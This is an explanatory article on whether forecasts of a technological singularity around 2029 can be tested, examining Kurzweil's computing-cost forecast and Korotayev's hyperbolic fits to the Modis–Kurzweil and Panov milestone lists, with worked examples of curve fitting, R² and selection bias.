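# Whether singularity dates such as 2029 can be tested, and how to check a fitted curve against later data

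## What the claims about 2029 say

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time when technology changes so fast, usually through artificial intelligence (AI) that improves itself, that people living before it can foresee little of what comes after. The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity grows without limit. According to Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the writer Vernor Vinge first applied the term to machine intelligence, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

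Several authors have predicted a year for the singularity, often between 2026 and 2045. Two separate claims give 2029. Kurzweil expects computers to reach human-level intelligence by then. The other date was calculated from a list of great events in the history of the universe, and it concerns the pace of history rather than computers.

### Two claims with one date

In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil recalled making two predictions for 2029 in 1999. The first was that a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a human judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The second was that there would be artificial general intelligence, by which he means a computer that can do anything a human can do. He still stands by 2029 and has a bet on the Turing test. He places the Singularity in 2045 and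 defines it as a merger in which people will connect their brains to computers in the cloud and think with both. He spoke of a billionfold increase in intelligence in the statement that *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions* reproduces, but of a millionfold increase in the lecture that MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) covered.

Kurzweil bases the 2029 date on the price of computing. He keeps a graph of how many calculations per second a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. The figure was 0.000007 in 1939 and had reached 135 billion by the time of the interview. He estimated that matching a human would take about a trillion calculations per second, and he read off the year in which the line would reach that number.

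The other 2029 comes from Andrey Korotayev, a Moscow scholar who applies mathematical models to very long stretches of history. He used a milestone list, which is a dated list of events that its compiler judges to be the great turning points of the past. Theodore Modis, working in Geneva, compiled the list and Kurzweil plotted it in his 2005 book, so it is called the Modis–Kurzweil list. Its 27 entries run from the origin of the Milky Way, which Modis put 10 billion years ago, to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to about 1995. The gaps between milestones shrink from billions of years to decades. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), Korotayev fitted a simple curve to the rate at which the milestones arrive, and the best-fitting curve becomes infinite in 2029. The date at which a fitted curve becomes infinite is called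 its pole. Korotayev interprets this date as a turning point after which the long acceleration gives way to slowing, and he does not expect anything to become infinite then.

So the success or failure of one claim would not affect the other. If a machine passed a strict Turing test in 2029, Kurzweil's forecast would be correct, but no entry in a list that ends in the 1990s bears on Turing tests. Korotayev remarks that his pole is the same as one of Kurzweil's dates, but his footnote explains that he meant a forecast that humans would become immortal, so the matching dates refer to different events.

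Some writers have nonetheless begun to combine the claims. In a Russian article titled, in translation, *The World Stands on the Threshold of the Era of Technological Singularity*, Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) treat human-level AI by 2027–2029 and the onset of the singularity as one subject, and they call the probability close to one based on the dates. Agreement between two dates adds little evidence unless each date has independent support.

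Other calculations like Korotayev's have given similar dates. He obtained 2027 from a second list of milestones, which the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled from different sources without knowing of Modis's work. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and found a pole at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026.

### Why a hyperbola has a pole and an exponential has none

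The simplest curve with a pole is y = 1/x. Its value is 0.1 at x = 10, 1 at x = 1, 100 at x = 0.01, and a million at x = 0.000001. As x falls toward zero, y grows without limit. At x = 0, y has no value because division by zero is undefined.

Korotayev's curve has this form, with x standing for the years left before the pole:

milestone rate = C / (pole − time)

The milestone rate is one divided by the number of years from one milestone to the next, and C is a constant. The curve is a hyperbola. In Korotayev's fit, C is about 2 and the pole is 2029. He calculates that in 1829, two hundred years before the pole, the formula gives 2/200, or one milestone a century. In the year 29, two thousand years before the pole, it gives one milestone in a thousand years.

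An exponential multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so its doubling time never changes. A hyperbola doubles each time half of the remaining years have gone. With the pole a hundred years off, the first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, the next 12.5, and the sum 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … never gets past 100. Infinitely many doublings fit into one century. An exponential that doubles every 50 years needs another 50 for each of them, so it has no date at which they are complete. A calculation with the two curves side by side shows how alike they look at first:

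| Years from the start | Hyperbola: 100 / (100 − years) | Exponential: doubles every 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 99 | 100 | 3.9 |
| 100 | no value | 4 |
| 500 | −0.25 | 1,024 |

The number in the last row is negative because the formula has passed its pole. Korotayev's formula would give minus one milestone a year in 2031, which is meaningless. A hyperbola must stop describing the data by its pole at the latest, whatever happens in the world.

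The two shapes come from two kinds of feedback. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, sets out the standard equations. A quantity that grows in proportion to its size follows an exponential, while one that grows in proportion to its size raised to any power above 1 follows a curve with a pole. In Korotayev's hyperbola the power is 2, so when the milestone rate has doubled, it climbs four times as fast. A curve can also grow faster than every exponential and still have no pole. The essay's example is the double exponential, whose exponent itself grows exponentially but whose value is finite on every date. Evidence that progress is speeding up, or even that it is faster than exponential, is therefore not enough to show that there is a pole.

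Kurzweil calls the acceleration in his milestone charts exponential, and one of those charts is titled "Countdown to Singularity". Korotayev objects that an exponential has no singularity. He is right about the mathematics, and when he draws both curves against the list, only the hyperbola follows the points. But Kurzweil had already said that he was not using the word in its mathematical sense. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) replied to critics who had extended one of his charts towards infinity, calling the extension "utterly invalid" and talk of infinity "not relevant". His metaphor is the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole past which an outside observer can hardly see, and where densities are large but finite. Korotayev treats the pole as an unknown and searches for the year that fits best, which is not quite the extension that Kurzweil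 condemned. Still, Kurzweil wrote that the only point of those charts was to show that acceleration had occurred, so he cannot be counted as a supporter of the 2029 pole.

An exponential has no pole but reaches every finite level on some date, so Kurzweil's own date of 2029 depends on the level he picks as the threshold. In the Science Friday interview, Kurzweil said that computing in the cloud gets twice as fast every year for the same money. At that pace, if matching a human took a thousand times more computing than he assumed, his date would be about ten years later.

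A pole is appealing largely because it comes out of the fit without anyone having to choose a threshold. But it requires a very strong assumption about the last stretch of the curve. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, illustrates this with a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. With one doubling every two years, the same thousandfold gain would take twenty years. Thorstad argues that anyone who projects such growth must show that it will last, and that fast growth so far is not enough to show this.

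### How to judge a fitted curve

Fitting a curve means choosing a formula with a few adjustable numbers and setting those numbers so that the curve runs as close as possible to the data. Suppose a gardener measures a sapling at the end of each of four years and finds heights of 20, 40, 50 and 70 centimetres. If she chooses a straight line, the best fit is height = 5 + 16 × years. It gives 21, 37, 53 and 69, so it misses by 1, 3, 3 and 1. It is the best fit because the squares of its misses add up to 20, which is less than for any other straight line. Korotayev used this method, called least squares, to find his pole.

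R² is the share of the variation in the fitted data that the curve reproduces, so a perfect fit has an R² of 1. The gardener's four heights lie 25, 5, 5 and 25 centimetres from their average of 45, and the squares of those distances add up to 1,300. Her line leaves 20 of the 1,300 unexplained, so R² is 1 − 20/1,300, or about 0.985. Korotayev reports an R² of 0.9989 for the Modis–Kurzweil list, which he takes to mean that the curve accounts for 99.89% of all the variation in the pace of change over billions of years.

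A flexible enough formula can easily produce a high R². If the gardener replaces her line, which has two adjustable numbers, with a cubic curve, which has four, she can fit all four heights exactly and get a perfect 1. The same curve then predicts that the sapling will be 120 centimetres tall after five years and 220 after six, because the slow third year affects its shape. This is overfitting, which means matching accidents of the data that do not recur in new data. The way someone selects the data can also introduce such accidents. Had the gardener written down only the measurements that looked right for a steadily growing tree, even her straight line would have fitted misleadingly well. Korotayev's formula has just three adjustable numbers for some two dozen points, so excess flexibility is not the main worry about 2029, but selection is a concern because somebody chose every event on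 a milestone list.

One protection is to use held-out data, observations that nobody used to choose or fit the curve. Suppose the sapling measures 84 centimetres at the end of its fifth year, when the line predicted 85 and the cubic 120. The line forecast far better despite its lower R², and the gardener could not have learned that from the R² values. The population curve of 1960 used figures up to 1958, so every later population count can test it in the same way.

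Held-out data can count against a claim only if the claim is falsifiable, meaning that its author has stated in advance some observable outcome that it rules out. "The sapling will stand between 80 and 90 centimetres at the end of year five" is falsifiable, but no measurement on any date could contradict "The sapling will be tall one day". *Appendix L*, a critical essay on Kurzweil, calls his vision "neither verifiable nor falsifiable". This criticism concerns his picture of a cosmos eventually filled by mind, which nobody could check from within history. It does not apply to his forecast that a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029, which judges can check once someone has set the rules.

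Whether it reaches the pole is harder to say. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite; people who use such models typically expect them to stop matching reality before the pole. That is a reasonable way to use a model, but if the curve may break down at any time before 2029, and nobody says when or how far it may depart from the data first, an uneventful 2029 does not count against it.

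The first question about such a date is whether the claim behind it rules anything out. The second is whether a good fit, even one of 0.9989, is evidence that the date means something. The third is what later data have shown, which can now be checked because the Modis–Kurzweil list stops in about 1995 and the data behind the population curve stop in 1958.

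## How a date is computed from a list of milestones

Korotayev's calculation uses only the dates of the milestones, so anyone with the list and a spreadsheet can repeat it. He turns the dates into rates, tries different years as the pole, and keeps the year for which the rates lie closest to a simple curve.

### Where the dates come from

Modis first analysed twenty milestones that he and some colleagues had listed in a brainstorming session, and critics objected that the choice could be biased. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he therefore combined thirteen timelines. They included Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, sets of dates from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, and a list by the biochemist Paul Boyer. He added the thirteenth, his own, partly because he needed data on the twentieth century. Of the other twelve, only Sagan's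 calendar covered that century, and it did so poorly.

The thirteen timelines held 302 dates. Modis sorted them into time buckets that grow wider towards the past, with widths set so that each bucket contained one cluster of dates. The peak of each cluster became a "canonical" milestone. Some peaks, including those of the last hundred years, contained a single date. This gave 28 milestones. Kurzweil left out the first, the Big Bang, leaving 27.

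Since a milestone stands for a cluster of events, its date may not match every event in its label. The list puts the extinction of the dinosaurs 54.6 million years ago, although they died out about 66 million years ago. Papers can also attach the same labels to different dates. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) places the invention of agriculture 19,200 years ago and techniques for starting fire 11,000 years ago, while Korotayev reverses the two dates, citing a misprint in one of Modis's earlier articles. The swap doesn't affect the pole because the calculation doesn't use the labels.

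Korotayev used this list because Modis had published all his dates. He found another of Kurzweil's milestone charts slightly more convincing, but he could not trace its data.

### From dates to a straight line

The calculation starts with the intervals between consecutive milestones. The industrial revolution is dated to 1775 (225 years before 2000) and modern physics to 1900, so the interval between them is 125 years. The last milestone has no successor yet, so 27 dates give 26 intervals.

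Korotayev then turns each interval into a milestone rate and assigns it to the milestone that begins the interval. The rate for 1775 is 1/125, or 0.008 milestones a year.

The next step is to choose a candidate date for the pole and count how many years before it each milestone falls. If the candidate is 2029, the milestone of 1775 falls 254 years before the pole and that of 1950 falls 79 years before it. If the candidate is 2060, the figures are 285 and 110. For a milestone a billion years ago, a change of 31 years makes no visible difference, so only the last few milestones can help distinguish between candidates.

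The curve to be fitted has three adjustable numbers, namely the pole, the constant C and an exponent β:

milestone rate = C / (years before the pole)^β

With β equal to 1 this is the hyperbola. To fit it, Korotayev uses logarithms. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power of ten that equals it, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and that of 0.01 is −2. In logarithms the formula becomes

log(milestone rate) = log(C) − β × log(years before the pole)

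This is a straight line with slope −β. For 1775, with the pole at 2029, the logarithm of the rate is −2.097 and the logarithm of the years before the pole is 2.405. Each of the 26 intervals gives one such pair, and least squares fits a line to them. The fit is repeated for every other candidate pole, and the chosen pole is the one whose line fits best.

Using logarithms also changes how much each error counts in the fit. The rates in the list run from one milestone in 6 billion years to one in 45 years. If the fit used the rates themselves, the recent ones would outweigh the rest. With logarithms, a rate that is 20% too high counts the same in the age of the first cells as in the twentieth century.

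Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, gives the result for the Modis–Kurzweil list:

milestone rate = 2.054 / (2029 − time)^1.003, with an R² of 0.9989

He treats the exponent as 1 and drops it, which leaves 2.054 / (2029 − time). A recalculation from his published dates, with the pole at 2029, gives the same R² when both quantities are in logarithms. The fit therefore explains 99.89% of the variation in the logarithm of the rate, rather than in the rate itself, which makes the figure less remarkable than it sounds.

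The table shows the whole list, with the interval that the simplified curve gives for each milestone. This calculated interval is the number of years from the milestone to 2029, divided by 2.054.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Interval to the next, in years | Interval from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milky Way, first stars | 10 billion | 6 billion | 4.9 billion |
| Life on Earth | 4 billion | 2 billion | 1.9 billion |
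| Cells with nuclei, sex | 2 billion | 1 billion | 970 million |
| Multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million | 487 million |
| Cambrian explosion, land plants | 430 million | 220 million | 209 million |
| First mammals, birds, dinosaurs | 210 million | 71 million | 102 million |
| Flowering plants | 139 million | 84.4 million | 67.7 million |
| First primates, mass extinction | 54.6 million | 26.1 million | 26.6 million |
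| First hominids | 28.5 million | 12 million | 13.9 million |
| First orangutan | 16.5 million | 11.4 million | 8 million |
| Chimpanzees and humans diverge | 5.1 million | 2.9 million | 2.5 million |
| Stone tools, *Homo erectus* | 2.2 million | 1.645 million | 1.07 million |
| *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 | 230,000 | 270,000 |
| Domestication of fire | 325,000 | 125,000 | 158,000 |
| Human DNA types differentiate | 200,000 | 94,300 | 97,400 |
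| Modern humans, burial | 105,700 | 69,900 | 51,500 |
| Rock art | 35,800 | 16,600 | 17,400 |
| Techniques for starting fire | 19,200 | 8,200 | 9,360 |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 5,370 |
| Wheel, writing, early empires | 4,907 | 2,470 | 2,403 |
| Greek democracy, Buddha | 2,437 | 997 | 1,201 |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 | 715 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 314 | 277 |
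| Industrial revolution | 225 | 125 | 124 |
| Modern physics, radio, cars | 100 | 50 | 63 |
| DNA structure, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | none yet | – |

The last rows are easy to check by hand. There are 254 years between 1775 and 2029, and 254 / 2.054 is about 124 years, compared with an actual interval of 125. For 1900, the remaining 129 years give an interval of about 63 years, compared with an actual 50. For 1950, the remaining 79 years give about 38, compared with an actual 45. The largest proportional error is much earlier, between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens*. The list puts them 1.645 million years apart, about 1.5 times the interval the curve gives.

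To match a single row exactly, the curve would need a pole at the milestone's date plus 2.054 times its interval. This gives 2032 for the 1775 milestone, 2003 for 1900, and 2042 for 1950. The fitted pole of 2029 is a compromise, since the short interval after 1900 pulls it earlier and the longer one after 1950 pulls it later.

### The second list

Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, listed what he called biospheric revolutions. He wrote that no exact method exists for selecting them and offered his list as a hypothesis. It begins with the origin of life 4 billion years ago, followed by the oxygen crisis, the Cambrian explosion, and the rise of the reptiles, the mammals and the apes. It continues with early stone tools, the Neolithic and urban revolutions, the empires and new thinkers of the first millennium BC, and the start of the Middle Ages. The last entries are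 the first industrial revolution around 1500, a second in the 1830s based on steam and electricity, and the information revolution of 1950. A Russian version adds the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991, which Korotayev uses only as the end of the interval that began in 1950. With that addition, the list has 20 dates and 19 intervals.

Korotayev found no sources in common between Panov's list and Modis's. Eighteen of Panov's thirty references were Russian works, while Modis relied on Western ones. The milestones also differ, and only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date in both lists. Modis has ten milestones between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, and Panov has seven.

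The idea of turning intervals into rates came from Panov, since Kurzweil had plotted the intervals themselves. Korotayev's method, applied to Panov's dates, gives a very similar equation:

| | Modis–Kurzweil list | Panov list |
|---|---|---|
| Pole | 2029 | 2027 |
| Constant C | 2.054 | 1.886 |
| Exponent β | 1.003 | 1.01 |
| R² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |

The agreement astonished Korotayev, who had doubted both authors' choice of milestones and many of their dates. He began to take their calculations seriously only when the same formula fitted both lists. But the more easily lists of this type produce such a fit, the less the agreement proves. Working out what C measures also shows that the constants are less alike than they look.

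### What the constant means

Suppose that each milestone lies r times closer to the pole than the one before. If one milestone comes x years before the pole, the next comes x/r years before it. The interval between them is x − x/r, which equals x × (r − 1)/r. The milestone rate is one divided by that:

milestone rate = [r / (r − 1)] / x

This is the hyperbola, with C = r / (r − 1). Solving for r gives r = C / (C − 1), so C = 2.054 gives r = 2.054/1.054, or about 1.95. The time left before the pole therefore roughly halves at each milestone, and each interval is about 0.51 times as long as the one before.

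The real intervals are much less regular than this. The 50-year interval after 1900 is 0.4 times as long as the one before it, while the 45-year interval after 1950 is 0.9 times as long as the one before it. The intervals shrink from 6 billion years to 45 years in 25 steps, by an average factor of 2.11 per step. Part of the gap between 2.11 and 1.95 comes from the exponent that Korotayev dropped. Using an exponent of 1.003 instead of 1 changes the rate by only 1% at a hundred years before the pole, but by 7% at ten billion. If the exponent is fixed at 1 in the fit and the pole stays at 2029, the best-fitting constant is about 1.97 and r is about 2.03. The rest of the gap comes from uneven spacing.

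Dropping the exponent matters more for Panov's list. Taken at face value, the constant of 1.886 gives an r of 2.13. Fixing the exponent at 1 and the pole at 2027 lowers the constant to about 1.67 and raises r to about 2.5. The steps in Panov's list really are longer than those in Modis's, because Panov covers the last 4 billion years with 20 milestones and Modis uses 26.

C therefore depends on how finely the compiler divides history, so there is no reason to look for a law of nature behind the number 2. Keeping only every second milestone of a perfectly regular list would square r, from 1.95 to 3.8, and lower C from 2.05 to 1.36 without moving the pole. C also depends on which point in its interval each rate is assigned to. Korotayev reports in a footnote that using the middle instead of the start brings C closer to 1 than to 2.

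### Why one author says "exponential" and another "hyperbolic"

A made-up list in which r is exactly 2 shows how the same milestones can fit both words:

| Milestone number | Years before the pole | Interval to the next, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 2 | 800 | 400 |
| 3 | 400 | 200 |
| 4 | 200 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 50 |

Each interval in the last column is half the one before, so the milestone rate doubles with every milestone. The rate therefore grows exponentially with the number of milestones. In each row, the interval is half of the years left, so the rate is 2 divided by the years left, which is a hyperbola in calendar time.

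The same holds for any r above 1. After n milestones the rate has grown by a factor of rⁿ, which is finite at every milestone. But the intervals between milestones, like the doubling times of any hyperbola, add up to a finite span, here 1,600 years. So an exponential in milestone number always implies a pole when the numbers are converted back into dates.

Modis used milestone number as his time axis because, he argued, recent milestones crowd together too densely for any exponential function of ordinary time to describe. He plotted the "complexity" that each milestone adds, which he defined as its importance divided by the interval to the next. Since he assumed that all the milestones were equally important, this complexity is proportional to the rate of milestones. His exponential fit grows by a factor of about 2.13 per milestone, close to the average factor of 2.11 by which successive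 intervals shrink.

He also wrote that a simple exponential law would mean an imminent singularity. The intervals he forecast with it shrink from 13.4 years to about five days and add up to roughly 25 years from the last milestone, so his exponential has a pole too, around 2020. He preferred an S-shaped curve, in which the milestones begin to spread out again.

Korotayev, who objects to the word "exponential", also fitted an exponential curve to the Modis–Kurzweil list against calendar time, and its R² was only 0.2755. The curve fits very poorly, since even at the pole it gives about one milestone every 140,000 years. This result rules out exponential growth per year, so Kurzweil's word is wrong if he meant that. It is not evidence against exponential growth per milestone, which Korotayev's own hyperbola implies. Modis also tested exponential growth per milestone, but set it aside in favour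 of his S-shaped curve.

Panov used a formula that contains the pole and the milestone number together:

date of milestone n = pole − T / α^n

Here T is the whole period of about 4 billion years, and α is the same quantity as r, the factor by which the remaining time shrinks at each step. Panov fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time left before the pole, plotted against the milestone number. The best fit gave α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and put the pole at 2004 ± 15 years. Korotayev got 2027 from almost the same dates. Both methods assume the same pattern, but Panov measures the fitting errors in the time left before the pole, while Korotayev measures them in the milestone rate. That difference is enough to move the pole by 23 years.

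## Why milestone lists give near-perfect fits

Almost any list of turning points that runs from the first stars to the Internet would give an R² close to 1, partly because of arithmetic and perhaps partly because of the way people choose milestones. The fits to the two lists have R² values of 0.9989 and 0.9991. Korotayev, however, calls the first fit "almost ideally accurate" and concludes that simple laws have governed the growth of complexity on Earth for billions of years.

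### Large misses and a high R²

R² compares the misses of a curve with the spread of the data:

R² = 1 − (average squared miss) / (variance of the data)

The variance is the average squared distance of the data from their mean. When it is large, even sizeable errors in the fit look small by comparison. The milestone rates in the Modis–Kurzweil list span eight powers of ten. Their logarithms run from −9.78 to −1.65, with a variance of 6.15 when calculated from the published dates.

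The curve's worst miss is the interval between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens*, which is about 1.5 times as long as the curve gives. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.176, and its square is 0.031. If all 26 intervals missed by that much, R² would still be 1 − 0.031/6.15, or 0.995. The same calculation for other sizes of miss gives:

| Typical miss, as a factor | R² |
|---|---|
| 1.21 | 0.9989 |
| 1.5 | 0.995 |
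| 2 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 0.963 |

Korotayev's R² therefore means that the real intervals typically differ from the curve by about a fifth. That is a good fit, though less extraordinary than "99.89%" suggests. Someone who guessed the weights of mammals from a two-gram shrew to a 150-tonne blue whale, and got every weight wrong by a factor of 1.5, would get an R² of about 0.995, mostly because the weights span such a wide range. For only the five intervals since the sixth century, the same curve has an R² of about 0.977, although its errors there are no larger than elsewhere.

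Modis, who compiled the dates, also distrusts this statistic. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis 2006), a review of Kurzweil's book, complains that Kurzweil displayed R² on his exponential fits as "a stamp of quality control". Modis's counterexample is a pair of straight lines, one steep and one almost flat. The coefficient is 1 because they correlate perfectly, yet one line is useless as a description of the other. This example does not count against Korotayev, because least squares chooses the line's height and slope to match the data, so it could not fit a flat line to steeply rising points.

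An R² near 1 does not show that a curve is the right one, or even the best available. Kurzweil fitted an exponential to the output of the American economy with an R² close to 1. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) compared that curve with an S-curve using chi-square, which divides the gap between the curve and each data point by that point's uncertainty, then squares and adds the results. A lower value means a better fit, and the S-curve scored 1,112 against 3,250 for the exponential.

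A high R² also doesn't show that the list's dates are accurate, because even a large dating error may barely affect it. The list places the extinction of the dinosaurs about 11 million years too late. Correcting the date shortens the interval before the extinction from 84.4 to 73 million years and lengthens the interval after it from 26.1 to 37.5 million, but changes R² by only about 0.00002.

### The same dates on both axes

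In most fits the two axes come from separate measurements. The gardener read the height of her sapling off a ruler and its age off a calendar. With milestones, both numbers come from the calendar, because the interval after a milestone is the difference between two dates on the other axis:

interval = (years from this milestone to the pole) − (years from the next milestone to the pole)

If all the milestones fall before the pole, no interval between them can be longer than the time left until the pole. An interval is much shorter than the time left only if the next milestone follows very soon. This keeps the points in a fairly narrow band on the chart, even when the milestones are quite unevenly spaced.

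Suppose each new milestone leaves between 30% and 70% of the time that remained before the pole, with no pattern in where it falls within that range. Each interval between milestones would then also be 30% to 70% of the time remaining at its start, which is within a factor of 1.53 of 46% of that time. For a list as widely spread as Modis's, R² still could not fall below about 0.994.

Random dates fit nearly as well. If you picked 27 dates at random on a logarithmic time scale, from 34 years to 10 billion years before the pole, some would fall almost on top of each other and others far apart. The average R² for such lists would still be about 0.97. Korotayev's R² is 0.9989, so his milestones are more evenly spaced than random dates would be, but much of that R² can be explained without a law of history.

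The hyperbola depends on the shared dates and also on the milestones being spread about evenly over powers of ten, with about as many between 1,000 and 10,000 years ago as between 100 million and a billion. If they were scattered at random over time, with every century equally likely, the typical interval would be a few hundred million years at any age and the fit would fail. The even spread over powers of ten comes either from when the events happened or from which events people chose to list.

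### One event per halving

Someone compiling a list of milestones can produce this spacing even if history isn't accelerating. Suppose a town's chronicle records one notable event every year for 1,600 years. A historian who wants a short list of turning points picks events from 1,600, 800, 400, 200, 100, 50 and 25 years ago. As in the made-up list with an r of 2, the milestone rate is exactly 2 divided by the years before the end point. This is a perfect hyperbola with its pole in the year the historian is writing, although the rate of notable events in the town never changed. A historian who chose events the same way 200 years later would get a pole 200 years later.

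The Modis–Kurzweil list has 27 milestones, close to the number this habit of choosing one event per halving would give. The oldest milestone is 10 billion years before 2029 and the newest is 34 years before it, a span of 28 halvings, or 29 milestones counting both ends. Counting back from 2000, which Modis took as the present, the newest is 5 years away, which gives 31 halvings and 32 milestones. A compiler would get exactly 27 by choosing one event each time the distance shrank by a factor of about 2.1 counting from 2029, or 2.3 counting from 2000.

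Modis's procedure may have strengthened the pattern, since each of his widening time buckets could yield only one milestone. If the buckets had been exactly equal in width on a logarithmic scale, almost any large collection of dates would have produced an evenly spaced list. Modis fitted the widths to the clusters instead, so his procedure did not guarantee even spacing, but it would still have counted two clusters in one bucket as one milestone.

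If selection explains the fit, the pole should lie near the date the list was compiled, though 2029 is 29 years after Modis's "present" of 2000. A strict halving rule applied in 2000 would have put entries at about 1988 and 1975, whereas the list has nothing between 1950 and 1995, and this gap moves the fitted pole later. But the fit is almost as good with the pole in 2000. With the exponent fixed at 1, R² is 0.9986 for that date and 0.9989 for 2029.

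### Why memory might thin out the past

Memory might produce the same pattern as a halving rule, even if nobody follows one on purpose. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that individuals and whole societies give equal amounts of memory to stretches of the past that double in length the further back they go. Events between two and four lifetimes ago would then take up as much room in the history books as events between four and eight lifetimes ago. Only a few events from each stretch would be remembered, so important events would always seem to come faster towards the present.

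Schmidhuber had made such a list himself. He set the end point at 2040 and counted back in lifetimes of 80 years, doubling the distance each time. He placed the personal computer and the World Wide Web half a lifetime before 2040, the society that emerged after the Second World War one lifetime before, and the second industrial revolution two lifetimes before. The list continues back through the Greeks, writing and agriculture to the spread of modern humans from Africa, 512 lifetimes (about 41,000 years) before 2040. He claimed that no date was off by much more than 10%. He found the same halving of intervals in the history of computing, with the first mechanical calculator in 1623, Babbage's programmable design about two centuries later, the theory and first working machines of the 1930s a century after that, and the Web in 1990 after another half-century.

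He also gave reasons to distrust the result. Born in 1963, he could not expect to live long past 2040, and he admitted that his wish to see the end point might lead him to notice patterns that suited it and ignore others. He added that Kurzweil's historians, all contemporaries, presumably shared a similar bias. As an example from another age, he imagined a historian writing in 1525, who could have listed Western book printing in about 1444, the European rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years later. If the intervals kept halving, to 12, 6, 3 and so on, all the intervals from 1444 would add up to 96 years, and history would have converged in 1540.

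The writer Kevin Kelly reached a similar conclusion from the way the charts are drawn. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on The Technium that Kurzweil answered in 2006, he argued that a graph with both axes in powers of ten will always show a singularity at time zero, which is the present. Kelly wrote that Benjamin Franklin would have seen one approaching if he had drawn Kurzweil's chart in 1800, and that people a thousand years from now will see one too. An axis that counts back from today has marks at 100 years, 10 years, 1 year and a tenth of a year ago, and never reaches zero, so a straight line that continues along it implies ever shorter intervals up to the present.

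Kelly argued in terms of exponential growth, which never reaches infinity at a finite date. His point about the axis holds for charts that count years back from the present, but Korotayev did not use the present as his zero. He tried many years and kept the one that fit best. Kelly's argument applies to Korotayev's fit only if Franklin would have chosen different milestones from Kurzweil, with more from the 1700s and fewer from long before, which is again the selection explanation.

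In an afterthought headed "Playing the Devil's Advocate", Modis wrote that people are naturally more aware of recent events, and that fewer events stand out the farther back one looks. He conceded that this alone might be enough to explain the pattern in his milestones. Somebody had told him, for example, that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the Internet. Modis wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone in a thousand years would know what Facebook or the Internet was. If recency does explain the pattern, then the pattern is not evidence of a singularity in 2045 or any other year.

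The three show that selection could produce the curve, but none tested whether it did. Schmidhuber did not measure how many pages history books give to each century, his historian of 1525 is invented, and nobody has Franklin's chart.

### Korotayev's case for a real acceleration

Korotayev's main reply is that Modis and Panov made the same discovery independently, as both confirmed to him. Modis published in 2002, and Panov presented his results at a Moscow seminar in November 2003 but first read Modis's article in March 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him. Their sources do not overlap either, except that the English version of Panov's article cites the Encyclopaedia Britannica, which Modis had also used. Korotayev therefore took Panov's dates from the earlier Russian version "for the sake of 'the purity of experiment'".

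He adds that the two lists contain largely different events. The two curves still came out nearly the same. Neither man had tried to fit Korotayev's equation, so neither could have adjusted his dates to suit it.

This rules out copying, but the two compilers may still have shared a habit. They worked at about the same time, and both wanted to cover billions of years in a couple of dozen entries. Each had to decide how much of the list to spend on the last thousand years and how much on the age of the dinosaurs. Even though one read Russian textbooks and the other read the Britannica, they could both have given distant periods fewer entries relative to their length.

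Modis's sources are also less independent than Kurzweil claimed. Kurzweil counted fifteen independent sources behind his chart, but according to Modis, one of these was only the average of thirteen others, and twelve were independent. The biochemist Paul Boyer supplied his list without dates, and Modis added them. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and he says that the other twelve heavily biased both of these lists.

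The differences between the two main lists can support either side. Korotayev uses them as proof that the compilers worked independently. But if the great turning points of the past stood out clearly, two careful compilers should have found largely the same ones. If the compilers shared a sense of how far apart entries should be, we would expect them to choose different events with similar spacing. A defender could answer that there are many real turning points, that they become more frequent over time, and that each compiler chose a different sample of them. Both explanations predict two similar curves, so the similarity isn't evidence for one over the other.

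The matching exponents and R² values are unsurprising, because any list in which the remaining time shrinks by a roughly constant factor has an exponent near 1, and any such list that covers many powers of ten has an R² near 1. The match between the poles, 2029 and 2027, is more striking, but the most recent intervals largely determine the pole, and the two lists are much alike there. Both have a milestone in 1950, and the interval after it ends in 1995 in one list and 1991 in the other. Korotayev himself writes that he "would not take too seriously" the close agreement among the poles, including the one from the population curve, because it involves "a very high degree of coincidence".

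Korotayev's case is stronger where it draws on population. Nobody picks population figures because they are memorable, and the 1960 curve had its pole 67 years in the future, so that pole was not an illusion centred on the year of writing. He reports calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that world population grew about 2.8 times between one of Panov's human-era revolutions and the next, while the intervals between revolutions shrank by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8. Korotayev considers this match "by no means a coincidence" and argues that the two processes drive each other, since more people produce more inventions and inventions allow more people to live.

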